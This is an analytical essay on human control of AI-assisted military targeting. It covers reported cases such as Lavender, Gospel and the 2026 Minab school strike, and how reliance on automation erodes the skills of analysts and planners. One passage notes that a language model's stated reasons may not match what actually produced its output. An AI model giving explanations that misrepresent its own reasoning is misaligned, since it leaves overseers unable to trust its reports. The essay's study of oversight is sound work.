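An operator is in a moral crumple zone only if they had no available means of avoiding the mistake. Among the air defence accidents, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 arguably meets this test, because poor training and the system's automatic mode turned his order into a launch. The adviser on the Vincennes who passed on the false altitude report is a weaker case, since the correct figure was on the display in front of him.

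In September 2026, witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a Washington think tank, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None of those listed came from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the hearing recorded little defence against the criticism.

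Supporters of the moral argument seldom mention that requiring a human to approve each strike could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose a machine acting alone would wrongly kill 30 civilians in a campaign, but 35 would die if a responsible officer had to approve every strike, because delays and mistaken rejections would let enemy launchers fire on a town. It would be hard to justify the five additional deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that somebody could answer for the rest. An officer or a minister could also answer for the decision to use the machine and for the limits set on it. The moral argument therefore strongly supports making someone answerable for each method of killing, but gives weaker support for requiring a person to approve each strike. Its support for individual approval is stronger when a strike depends on facts or aims that nobody considered when setting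 the limits.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known test of both arguments comes from Gaza. Israel's Gospel system, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israel Defense Forces until 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day when the military activated it in the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America identified a flaw in the system's training. The military had discarded material that analysts had examined and rejected, so the system had data on what was a target but little on what was not, and its training left out the analysts' expertise in ruling targets out.

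In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military's Lavender system had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the military approved wide use of the system after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

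The Israeli military disputes this account and has called some of the claims baseless. It says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that military directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The Cove treats the time per target, the error rate and the size of the list as contested. It argues that under either version the military needed a clear procedure for how people exercise their authority, one that could withstand outside review.

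If the officers are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample's accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men would have been on it by mistake. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt that means, but an average for the list does not show whether a particular man was listed by mistake. An officer who approved him in 20 seconds could not have explained why he had to die, beyond saying that the system had listed him. If the military is right, an analyst examined the case independently and can give reasons. The directives describe what analysts should do, so they cannot show which version is true. Records of what each analyst looked at, and how many names they rejected, could do much to settle the question.

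### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern town of Minab. There is no final death toll. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a figure of at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In June, Bloomberg reporting carried by the Los Angeles Times put the toll at nearly 200, and in September at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

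The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not published its investigation by early December. Advisers to Hegseth told staff they would hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from unnamed officials.

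Those officials describe old data and several missed chances to correct it. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that the two sites had separate entrances and walls between them by 2017, and that the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). But the analyst typed the remark into a tool with no link to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Over the following years, staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry.

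American doctrine includes a further check called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement over what a target is. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reported that Central Command did vet targets before the war, yet the school stayed on the list. The command's civilian-harm staff, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, never looked at the site.

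AI appears in these findings as one factor among several. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the investigation said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. It is unclear why they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that used to take hours had come to take minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. None of the published findings establishes that AI caused the strike. In late November, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the Armed Services Committee, still said she had no reason to think AI had played any part in targeting in Iran but needed to know for certain, according to the Iranian outlet ABNA24's *US senator calls for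 stronger human oversight of military AI*.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual case of automation bias, which usually involves trusting a machine's wrong answer. Here, people took the lack of a warning to mean that a check had taken place.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. In the mission's view, the United States acted recklessly because it struck while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission's account of the intelligence differs from Bloomberg's. It says that American forces relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it properly, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts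 could be true, since the database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding, and accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of anti-American bias.

The Minab strike only partly supports the case for experts. One expert recognised the change from imagery years before the strike, but other trained people later reviewed the building and left its entry unchanged. A simple automated comparison with a public map might have done better. According to a person quoted in the Los Angeles Times, Palantir has added a function since the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and it has already caught some anomalies. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target now arguably includes running an automated check of this kind.

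The strike also shows how responsibility can be lost without anyone ending up in a moral crumple zone. According to Bloomberg, the analyst knew about the changes but did not choose the target, while the commanders who chose it never received the remark. Software suppliers, database managers and the officials who cut the staff each played a smaller part. American doctrine holds the commander responsible for the decision to strike, but by early December nobody had publicly explained this one. In July President Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

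### Whether the responsible person must be an expert

One objection to the legal argument is that, as Lyngaas reports, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain. A new treaty is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). The definition discussed there would have excluded software like Maven anyway.

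The objection is correct that the law sets no explicit limit on such software, but it sets none on binoculars or informers either, and a commander who relies on those must still verify the target as far as is feasible. These general duties apply to any tool. They do not reserve particular steps for people, so a commander could lawfully accept a vehicle label from software that had proved reliable in similar conditions, just as gunners accept a computed firing solution after a check. Competence becomes a legal matter when the software's reliability is unproven, or when the decision depends on information the software cannot have, such as the arrival of displaced families. Courts also seldom try commanders for misjudged strikes, so the legal duty protects civilians mainly where armed forces take it seriously.

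A second objection is that people can be responsible for decisions they lack the expertise to make themselves. A defence minister can answer to parliament for a strike without being able to read a satellite image, and a hospital director answers for operations they could not perform. The only knowledge the protocol explicitly requires is in Article 83, which says that authorities responsible for applying it must be fully acquainted with its text. It does not require the person who approves a strike to be able to tell a launcher from a lorry.

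This objection defeats the claim that an expert must sign every approval, but expertise is still needed because the minister and the director both depend on people who have it. A non-expert can rely on specialists only if they are at hand. The commander in the village, for example, had never heard of the fuelled missile until the weapons officer spoke up. Responsibility therefore calls for someone competent in the chain, close enough to the decision to give answers in time.

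Language models can give reasons when asked, often better organised than a tired officer's, but they cannot yet replace the specialist, for two reasons. First, a model's stated reasons do not always match what produced its output, so questioning it is less informative than it seems, though researchers may find ways to check. Second, a specialist who assures a commander that a building is empty shares responsibility for what follows, and can lose a career or face a court for lying or failing to look. A program cannot be held responsible in this way. A company could accept liability in its place, but after Minab Palantir said that the underlying data were not its responsibility. Until a supplier accepts liability, a commander who wants to know whether a building is still a barracks needs someone on the staff who can tell from the image.

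## How expertise is lost when machines do the analysis

Analysts learn through practice to tell a barracks from a school in a satellite image. When software takes over that work, the practice stops and expertise can be lost. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine does the work that used to teach it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a medical review, traces both terms to the physicians Berzin and Topol. A headquarters staff can also lose its shared understanding of a situation, because nobody there built the analysis and so nobody knows how its parts fit together.

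These losses happen at different speeds. A headquarters can lose its shared understanding overnight and recover it the next day. A skilled analyst loses proficiency over months or years and may regain it with practice. If newcomers never learn to do the analysis themselves, it may take a decade for anyone to notice, when the people who learned to work without machines retire.

### The ironies of automation

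*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. But operators keep their skill by running the plant. An operator who has only watched it for a year may overcorrect after taking over, and then cannot tell whether the plant's odd behaviour comes from the original fault or from those corrections. Operators usually have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than normal running, yet automation has reduced their practice.

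Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. People learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge thought that trainees taught this only in a classroom would not understand or remember much of it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

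Watching the machine does not replace this practice. Even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Some managers made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

More accurate software makes the loss of expertise worse, because reviewers have fewer errors to practise on. A reviewer who handles 100 recommendations a day has about ten errors to find each day if the software is wrong one time in ten, but only about one every ten days if it is wrong one time in 1,000. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

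Her paper is mostly argument, supported by a few studies of operators, and its conclusions about chemical plants may not fully apply to a military headquarters. The military problem is harder in one respect, because a flawed plan sets off no alarm and the staff may not know they should take over. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, points out that soldiers must also stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

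### What an officer learns from a running estimate

Staff in a headquarters get much of their practice at analysis by keeping their section's running estimate up to date. War on the Rocks calls the estimate the basic unit of staff work.

Imagine a captain who keeps the fuel estimate for a brigade. The brigade has 120,000 litres and burns about 40,000 a day, so it should be able to operate for three days. While collecting the figures, the captain discovers that one battalion has sent yesterday's number again and that the daily rate is based on dry roads. When it starts to rain, the captain raises the daily figure to 60,000 litres and tells the operations section that the brigade has fuel for two days, which rules out the longer of its two routes.

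The finished estimate may be a single line, such as "two days". The captain who made it also knows which reports are unreliable and which assumption would change the answer, and expects the brigade to burn about 60,000 litres of fuel the next day. If it burns 90,000, the captain will be surprised and ask why, like the fire commanders in Klein's model. An officer who has made no prediction has less reason to be surprised. That day's figures also give the captain quick, clear feedback on the prediction.

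If software collects the reports and writes the estimate, the captain only has to question it. The captain can still check the arithmetic, ask where a number came from and test the assumptions the software lists. After five years of building estimates, an officer may do this very well, with more time for it than before. But an officer who has never built one will struggle to notice an assumption the software left out, such as the dry roads.

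Building estimates also helps staff sections understand how their work affects each other. Because the captain explained the fuel problem, the operations officer knows why the brigade is taking the short route, and the intelligence officer knows to watch the bridge on it. Bainbridge described something similar in control rooms, where manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and decisions they would need later, rather than memorising raw data. An operator who has to take over suddenly starts without those predictions and decisions.

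If software reconciles the fuel, the routes and the enemy reports and sends everyone a finished plan, every officer knows that the brigade is taking the short route, but perhaps none knows why. Suppose the enemy then destroys the bridge on that route. Officers who built the plan can say at once that the long route would need more fuel than the brigade has, while officers who only received it have to work that out or ask the software again, if it is still running. This can happen even to a staff of skilled experts, and further general training would not prevent it, because they lack knowledge of this particular plan.

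Traditional staffs can also lack a shared understanding. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present unrefined data. Each added speciality, such as cyber or space, also creates another section whose work has to fit with everyone else's. Software that recorded its reason for choosing a short route and showed it to everyone might leave a staff better informed than tired officers passing messages between tents would.

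### Pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots have some of the longest experience of the effects of advanced automation, having worked with it for decades. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether the same happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers.

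In one study, 16 airline pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. They could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids switched off. They did worse at the thinking that flying requires. Without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude.

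The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. When the altimeter in front of them lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, with correct altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit. Someone reviewing AI recommendations could likewise sense that something is wrong but not work out which source to believe.

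Casner and colleagues had no comparison group and no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not show that automation caused these problems. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Following the computer's work closely may preserve the skill, or attentive people may simply fly better. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

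Pilots may lose more of their manual control skill than these results suggest, because the 16 pilots were volunteers. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 pilots, nearly all picked at random by a European airline. The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had made only three or four landings in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours each and had made almost 17 landings. When flying an approach by hand, seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) strayed outside the licensing limits.

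The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice may not explain the whole difference. But their long experience did not guarantee current skill. Staff work is more like navigation and fault-finding than steering, so it may depend on the kind of skill that fades faster.

### Doctors and AI detection

The most direct evidence about deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) compared how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations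 before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent).

If AI caused that fall, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

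A larger trial then found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate after they stopped using it was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

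The Norwegian data do not rule out a small lasting loss among experienced doctors, but they make one as large as the Polish fall unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. They are weaker evidence about the newer doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, an effect that could wear off once the help is gone. Even a temporary effect would matter in a headquarters that loses its network during a battle, because officers who rely on the software would, like the Polish doctors, suddenly have to work without it.

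In both studies the doctors still did the whole examination themselves while the software highlighted areas on the screen. An officer who receives a finished estimate gets much less practice than those doctors did, so the medical results may understate the risk to military staffs.

### When newcomers never learn

Suppose an intelligence organisation has 100 junior analysts and one in five becomes a senior expert, giving it 20 experts. If software lets it cut the junior posts to 40 and the same share become experts, it will have eight. If an expert takes 12 years to develop, the shortage will appear about 12 years after the cut, because the current experts trained before it. Hiring more juniors at that point would take another 12 years to fix the shortage. A company could fill the gap by recruiting experienced people from a rival, but armed forces promote mostly from within.

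The share of juniors who become experts could change as well. To get 20 experts from 40 juniors, the organisation would have to train half of them to that level, which it might achieve through better selection and teaching. But if the 40 spend their days approving finished analysis, the share could fall to one in ten, leaving four experts. The organisation may also need fewer experts than before, as Maven's staffing figures suggest, although careful review requires competent people too.

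War on the Rocks recommends cutting the most jobs among people who produce information and the fewest among those with the expertise to challenge it. That is sensible for a headquarters in the short term. But some of the people who now produce information would later have gained the expertise to challenge it, so a force that made these cuts everywhere would eventually run short of the officers it meant to protect.

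In the clearest experiment on whether people learn less with AI, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a code library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could supply the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who did not, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give 17 per cent). The gap was widest on debugging, or working out why a program fails, which anyone who reviews AI-written code must be able to do. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them more.

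The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 26 people in it completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. A supervisor who saw only the finished work would have thought the AI group more capable.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, whereas seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the trial that it does not settle whether the scores predict long-term skill. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, so the finding runs against his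 employer's commercial interest. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user.

More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so most were beginners only with this library. The result may therefore apply to a senior officer who moves to an unfamiliar kind of work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that doctors, too, can have long general experience and still be novices with a particular kind of case. It also warns of "mis-skilling", or learning something false from the machine's errors. A trainee whose software keeps labelling timber lorries as launchers, for example, may come to see every long vehicle under trees as a launcher.

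*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. Those who asked did worse after the help was removed, and people asked more often when help cost them less. People who ask for help may already be struggling, so the result is weaker evidence than Shen and Tamkin's study, which used random assignment.

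Finished work also becomes a poorer guide to who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website and checked which of them entered contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The pattern was consistent with these contests screening out people who used AI instead of practising, but not those who used it alongside practice. On the website, both groups could submit equally good work. A colonel who receives equally polished briefings from two captains has the same difficulty telling which of them understands the subject.

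This evidence does not show how much learning AI prevents across a whole workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves widespread harm.

### How little is known about analysts and planners

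No published study appears to measure whether intelligence analysts or military planners lose skill, or fail to gain it, after working with AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue from Clausewitz that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, and predict that relying on AI will weaken it. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* warns that officers who depend on AI-generated solutions could lose the ability to analyse a situation themselves. The West Point experiment measured how often cadets followed wrong advice, but did not test how their skills changed over time. Language models gave the 101st Airborne brigade more time for war-gaming, which might even have improved its officers' skills, but this was only one exercise.

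The argument that AI erodes military expertise rests mainly on analogy with aviation, medicine and programming. The analogy is strongest for tasks that give quick feedback, such as reading images, estimating fuel or predicting where an enemy brigade will move overnight, and weakest for long-range political forecasts, where analysts have little expertise to lose because practice builds little of it.

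### Which skills to keep

Some skills are no longer worth maintaining. None of Casner's 16 pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon alone, which does no harm on an ordinary flight because the computer and its map do the job better. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) reports that the Pentagon staff officers who do the daily paperwork still produce charts, papers and briefings much as their predecessors did in 1956. Canter wants to automate much of this work but warns that going too far would weaken the staff's critical thinking.

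New skills may also replace old ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described work that had been beyond them, and 12 per cent described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* suggests that AI is adding to the skills an officer needs without replacing the core ones.

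The survey records what developers believe they can now do, but it doesn't show how well they do it. Choudhuri also argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to do the judging. At least one of the new skills, directing AI agents, therefore depends on the older skill of judging work.

A force cannot practise every skill, so it needs a way to choose which to keep. A skill is worth keeping if people need it to detect the machine's failures, work without the machine or learn a more advanced skill. Copying detections by hand from one system to another, as staff did before Maven, serves none of these purposes. Staff can probably stop practising exact fuel arithmetic as well, but they should keep practising rough estimation, because an officer who expects about 60,000 litres will question a figure of 600,000.

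The ability to work without the machine matters more when the work cannot wait. Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically if stopping is simple and cheap, because then nobody needs the skill to rescue it. Similarly, a headquarters that loses its software can often leave a parked vehicle alone until the system returns, but it cannot postpone air defence or stop supplying a brigade that has two days' fuel left.

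Averages can understate the value of practising without software. Suppose that, without software, a practised staff produces workable plans 70 per cent of the time and an unpractised one 50 per cent. If the software fails on one day in 50, practice raises the overall success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. But an enemy who can jam the network will do so on the day of the attack, when practice raises the success rate by the full 20 points.

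Judging which tasks teach a higher skill is harder, because experienced people tend to believe that whatever they had to do as juniors was good for them. It helps to ask whether a task requires a junior to make a judgement, and whether the junior later finds out if it was right. Identifying vehicles in images requires such a judgement, unlike formatting slides, and it teaches well if someone later confirms what the vehicles were. Bainbridge's example of operators writing down numbers without noticing them suggests that repetition alone is not enough.

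The skills a force should keep will change as software improves. If a second program becomes better than people at catching the first one's mistakes, the force will need fewer people who can read images to check the first program's work. It should still be slow to give up a skill completely, because there may be nobody left to teach it later. Keeping a skill that is no longer useful wastes some training hours, but the force can stop at any time.

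## Training, practice and careers that preserve expertise

Once a force has decided which skills to keep, it has to make people practise them, even when software would do the work faster. Airlines and navies have done this for years. For intelligence and planning staffs, there is mostly advice that nobody has tested yet.

### Learning by hand before using the tool

One way to prevent never-skilling is to have newcomers do a task unaided before they get the software. A captain new to a brigade's fuel section would spend the first few weeks collecting the battalions' reports, forecasting the next day's fuel use and comparing each forecast with what the brigade burned. The captain would then start using the software's forecasts, with some idea of what a reasonable answer looks like and which battalions send in old figures.

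Pilots learn in a similar order. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises airlines to design every course on the principle that manual flight is the foundation of other technical flying skills. Harvey likewise argues that officers develop judgement over years of working from doctrine, a process in which a language model takes no part.

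Some of the evidence that unaided practice matters comes from schools. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a Wharton study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students with generative AI did better while practising, but did 17 per cent worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Some students used a version that offered hints instead of answers, and they did about as well in the exam as those without AI.

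Both this study and Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers support giving newcomers plenty of practice without ready-made answers. Neither tested whether all of that practice must come before newcomers start using the software. A trainee who alternated between working alone and working with the software might learn just as much.

The main drawback of practising by hand is the time it takes. If an estimate takes three hours by hand and 20 minutes with software, a trainee who writes 40 by hand spends about 107 extra hours on them, or nearly three working weeks. That is a short time for a skill an officer will use for ten years. But a headquarters at war may not have three weeks to spare, so most of this learning has to happen in peacetime.

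### Working with the software switched off

People need regular practice to keep a skill, as the US Navy learned after it cut training in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, stars and planets. Its university officer programme stopped teaching the subject in 2000, and *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Naval Academy followed in 2006. The decision was understandable because satellite positioning (GPS) is accurate to within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles out, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. But an enemy can jam GPS, and ships had no backup. The Navy restored the training for ship navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, and the Academy resumed classes in 2015.

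The Academy could fit only three hours of celestial navigation into an existing course. HeraldNet reported that these hours taught the theory, but that midshipmen were unlikely to plot courses by the stars straight away.

The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* describes how the crew of the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, during a deployment in 2021 and 2022, sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to the San Diego area in six days without GPS or electronic charts. To prepare them, the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Caroline Stanton, had sailors and watch officers keep separate celestial plots from San Diego to Guam and again from Japan to Hawaii. During the voyage, a second team silently tracked the ship's position on GPS, with orders to intervene if it strayed 10 nautical miles off course. The ship averaged about two miles off track and reached five only once.

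This one voyage suggests that a crew can rebuild a neglected skill within months if somebody can still teach it. It does not show what an average crew could do, because this one had an enthusiastic navigator and an instructor from the Navy's surface warfare school on board. The instructor, Walt O'Donnell, said the voyage proved that the Navy had at least one such navigator, and he bet that there were a few more. The hidden safety team is also worth copying. A planning cell could write a plan unaided while a second team checked it with the software and stepped in only to prevent a dangerous mistake.

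Airlines have made unaided practice routine. US regulations, set out in eCFR's *Pilots*, require airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator every 24 months, including departures, arrivals and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. FAA's non-binding *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights too, when the captain decides conditions are suitable. It advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

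The FAA based this guidance on accidents and incidents in which poor control of the flight path played a part. This evidence makes it plausible that practice helps, but doesn't show how much. Leaving the choice to the captain is a weakness, since only two of Casner's 16 pilots said they ever practised with every aid switched off. A busy planning staff would probably keep postponing practice too, so commanders should schedule it in advance. If planning skills fade like the procedural and navigational skills that pilots lost within four months in the 1971 experiment, staff should practise more often than every two years.

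*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* recommends that armies run "AI-off" drills and have leaders write their own courses of action and compare them. The drills also have to remove the software's earlier work, because staff who begin with an enemy assessment that AI wrote the day before practise only the last part of the job.

In a war the software may also keep running on bad data, which is harder to notice than a blank screen. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* calls for tests with degraded communications, enemy interference and ambiguous contacts. Exercise staff could, for instance, freeze one battalion's position reports for six hours and see whether anyone asks why the battalion appears to have stopped moving.

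The conditions of a drill also matter. John Spencer, a retired Army officer, told Military Times that people must be put under stress to test their judgement, and the former Marine Bailey Weis said that differences between people emerge as fatigue and lack of sleep accumulate. A drill with rested officers in a quiet office reveals little about how they would plan on their third night in the field.

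These exercises take staff time and equipment. The aviation rules let an airline that cannot get enough simulator hours apply to train in another way for up to a year, which suggests that shortages do limit training. A planning cell doesn't need such a simulator, but while it practises, someone else has to do its work or the work has to wait.

### Practising on flawed recommendations

Planning without software does not teach officers to catch the software's mistakes. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* therefore calls for training scenarios in which the software makes plausible but flawed recommendations. An instructor might alter a few plans in a sound set so that one sends tanks over a bridge that cannot bear them, another relies on infrared-guided weapons under thick cloud, and a third rests on a misreading of the rules of engagement. Harvey reports that language models systematically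 misinterpreted such rules in a defence evaluation, so the third error is realistic.

Instructors have to plant errors at a higher rate than the software makes them. If 3 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, a session with 20 of them has a 54 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), in which case trainees would learn nothing about catching one. Five errors in 20 would give them some practice, but they may come to expect errors too often. Instructors should therefore tell trainees the real rate and include some sessions with few errors or none.

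No published trial appears to show that this training makes military staffs better at catching errors, and related evidence suggests how it could fail. Many of the Australian trainees who watched wrongly labelled video clips stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. A course that only rewards finding faults could produce the same distrust, so instructors should also count the good plans that trainees reject. Training could also fail if the faults are familiar, which may explain why practice with puzzling instruments did not help Casner's pilots. The FAA warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones.

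*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. A training exercise will therefore overstate officers' vigilance if trainees can reject a plan with one click but officers in the real headquarters have to write a page of reasons.

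Writing good errors requires someone who knows the subject well enough to make them plausible. If each takes two hours to write and check, five a month for ten months would take 100 hours of an expert's time. Several headquarters could share the same set, although the answers would soon spread.

### Teaching how statistical systems fail

Officers are more likely to find errors if they know where to expect them. A useful first lesson is that a label's reliability depends on how common the object is. Suppose a detection model recognises 95 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In a region with 20 launchers and 10,000 lorries, it will flag about 19 launchers and 100 lorries, so fewer than one flag in six is right. If the enemy then moves 18 of the launchers away, only about one flag in 50 will be right, even though the software is the same. An officer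 who has worked through this example will ask how many launchers the enemy is likely to have in the area before relying on the label.

Kahn and colleagues did not isolate the effect of training, so the cadets' good results at West Point do not show that AI education works. To evaluate its AI teaching, the academy would have to test cadets before and after a course, or randomly choose which cadets take it first and compare them with those still waiting.

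The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, accepting a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues note that it did not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Officials' accounts of the Minab strike describe an error of omission, so even a perfect score on the West Point test would not show whether an officer would have noticed that the target was a school.

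Access to AI has grown quickly across the US military. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that the Pentagon offered free training to all its employees when it launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, but that personnel gave the platform mixed reviews and had many questions about using it in their daily work. Getting a useful answer from a chatbot is a different skill from knowing when to reject its answer. Training that mainly makes people enthusiastic about AI could even do harm if people with favourable views of it correct fewer of its mistakes.

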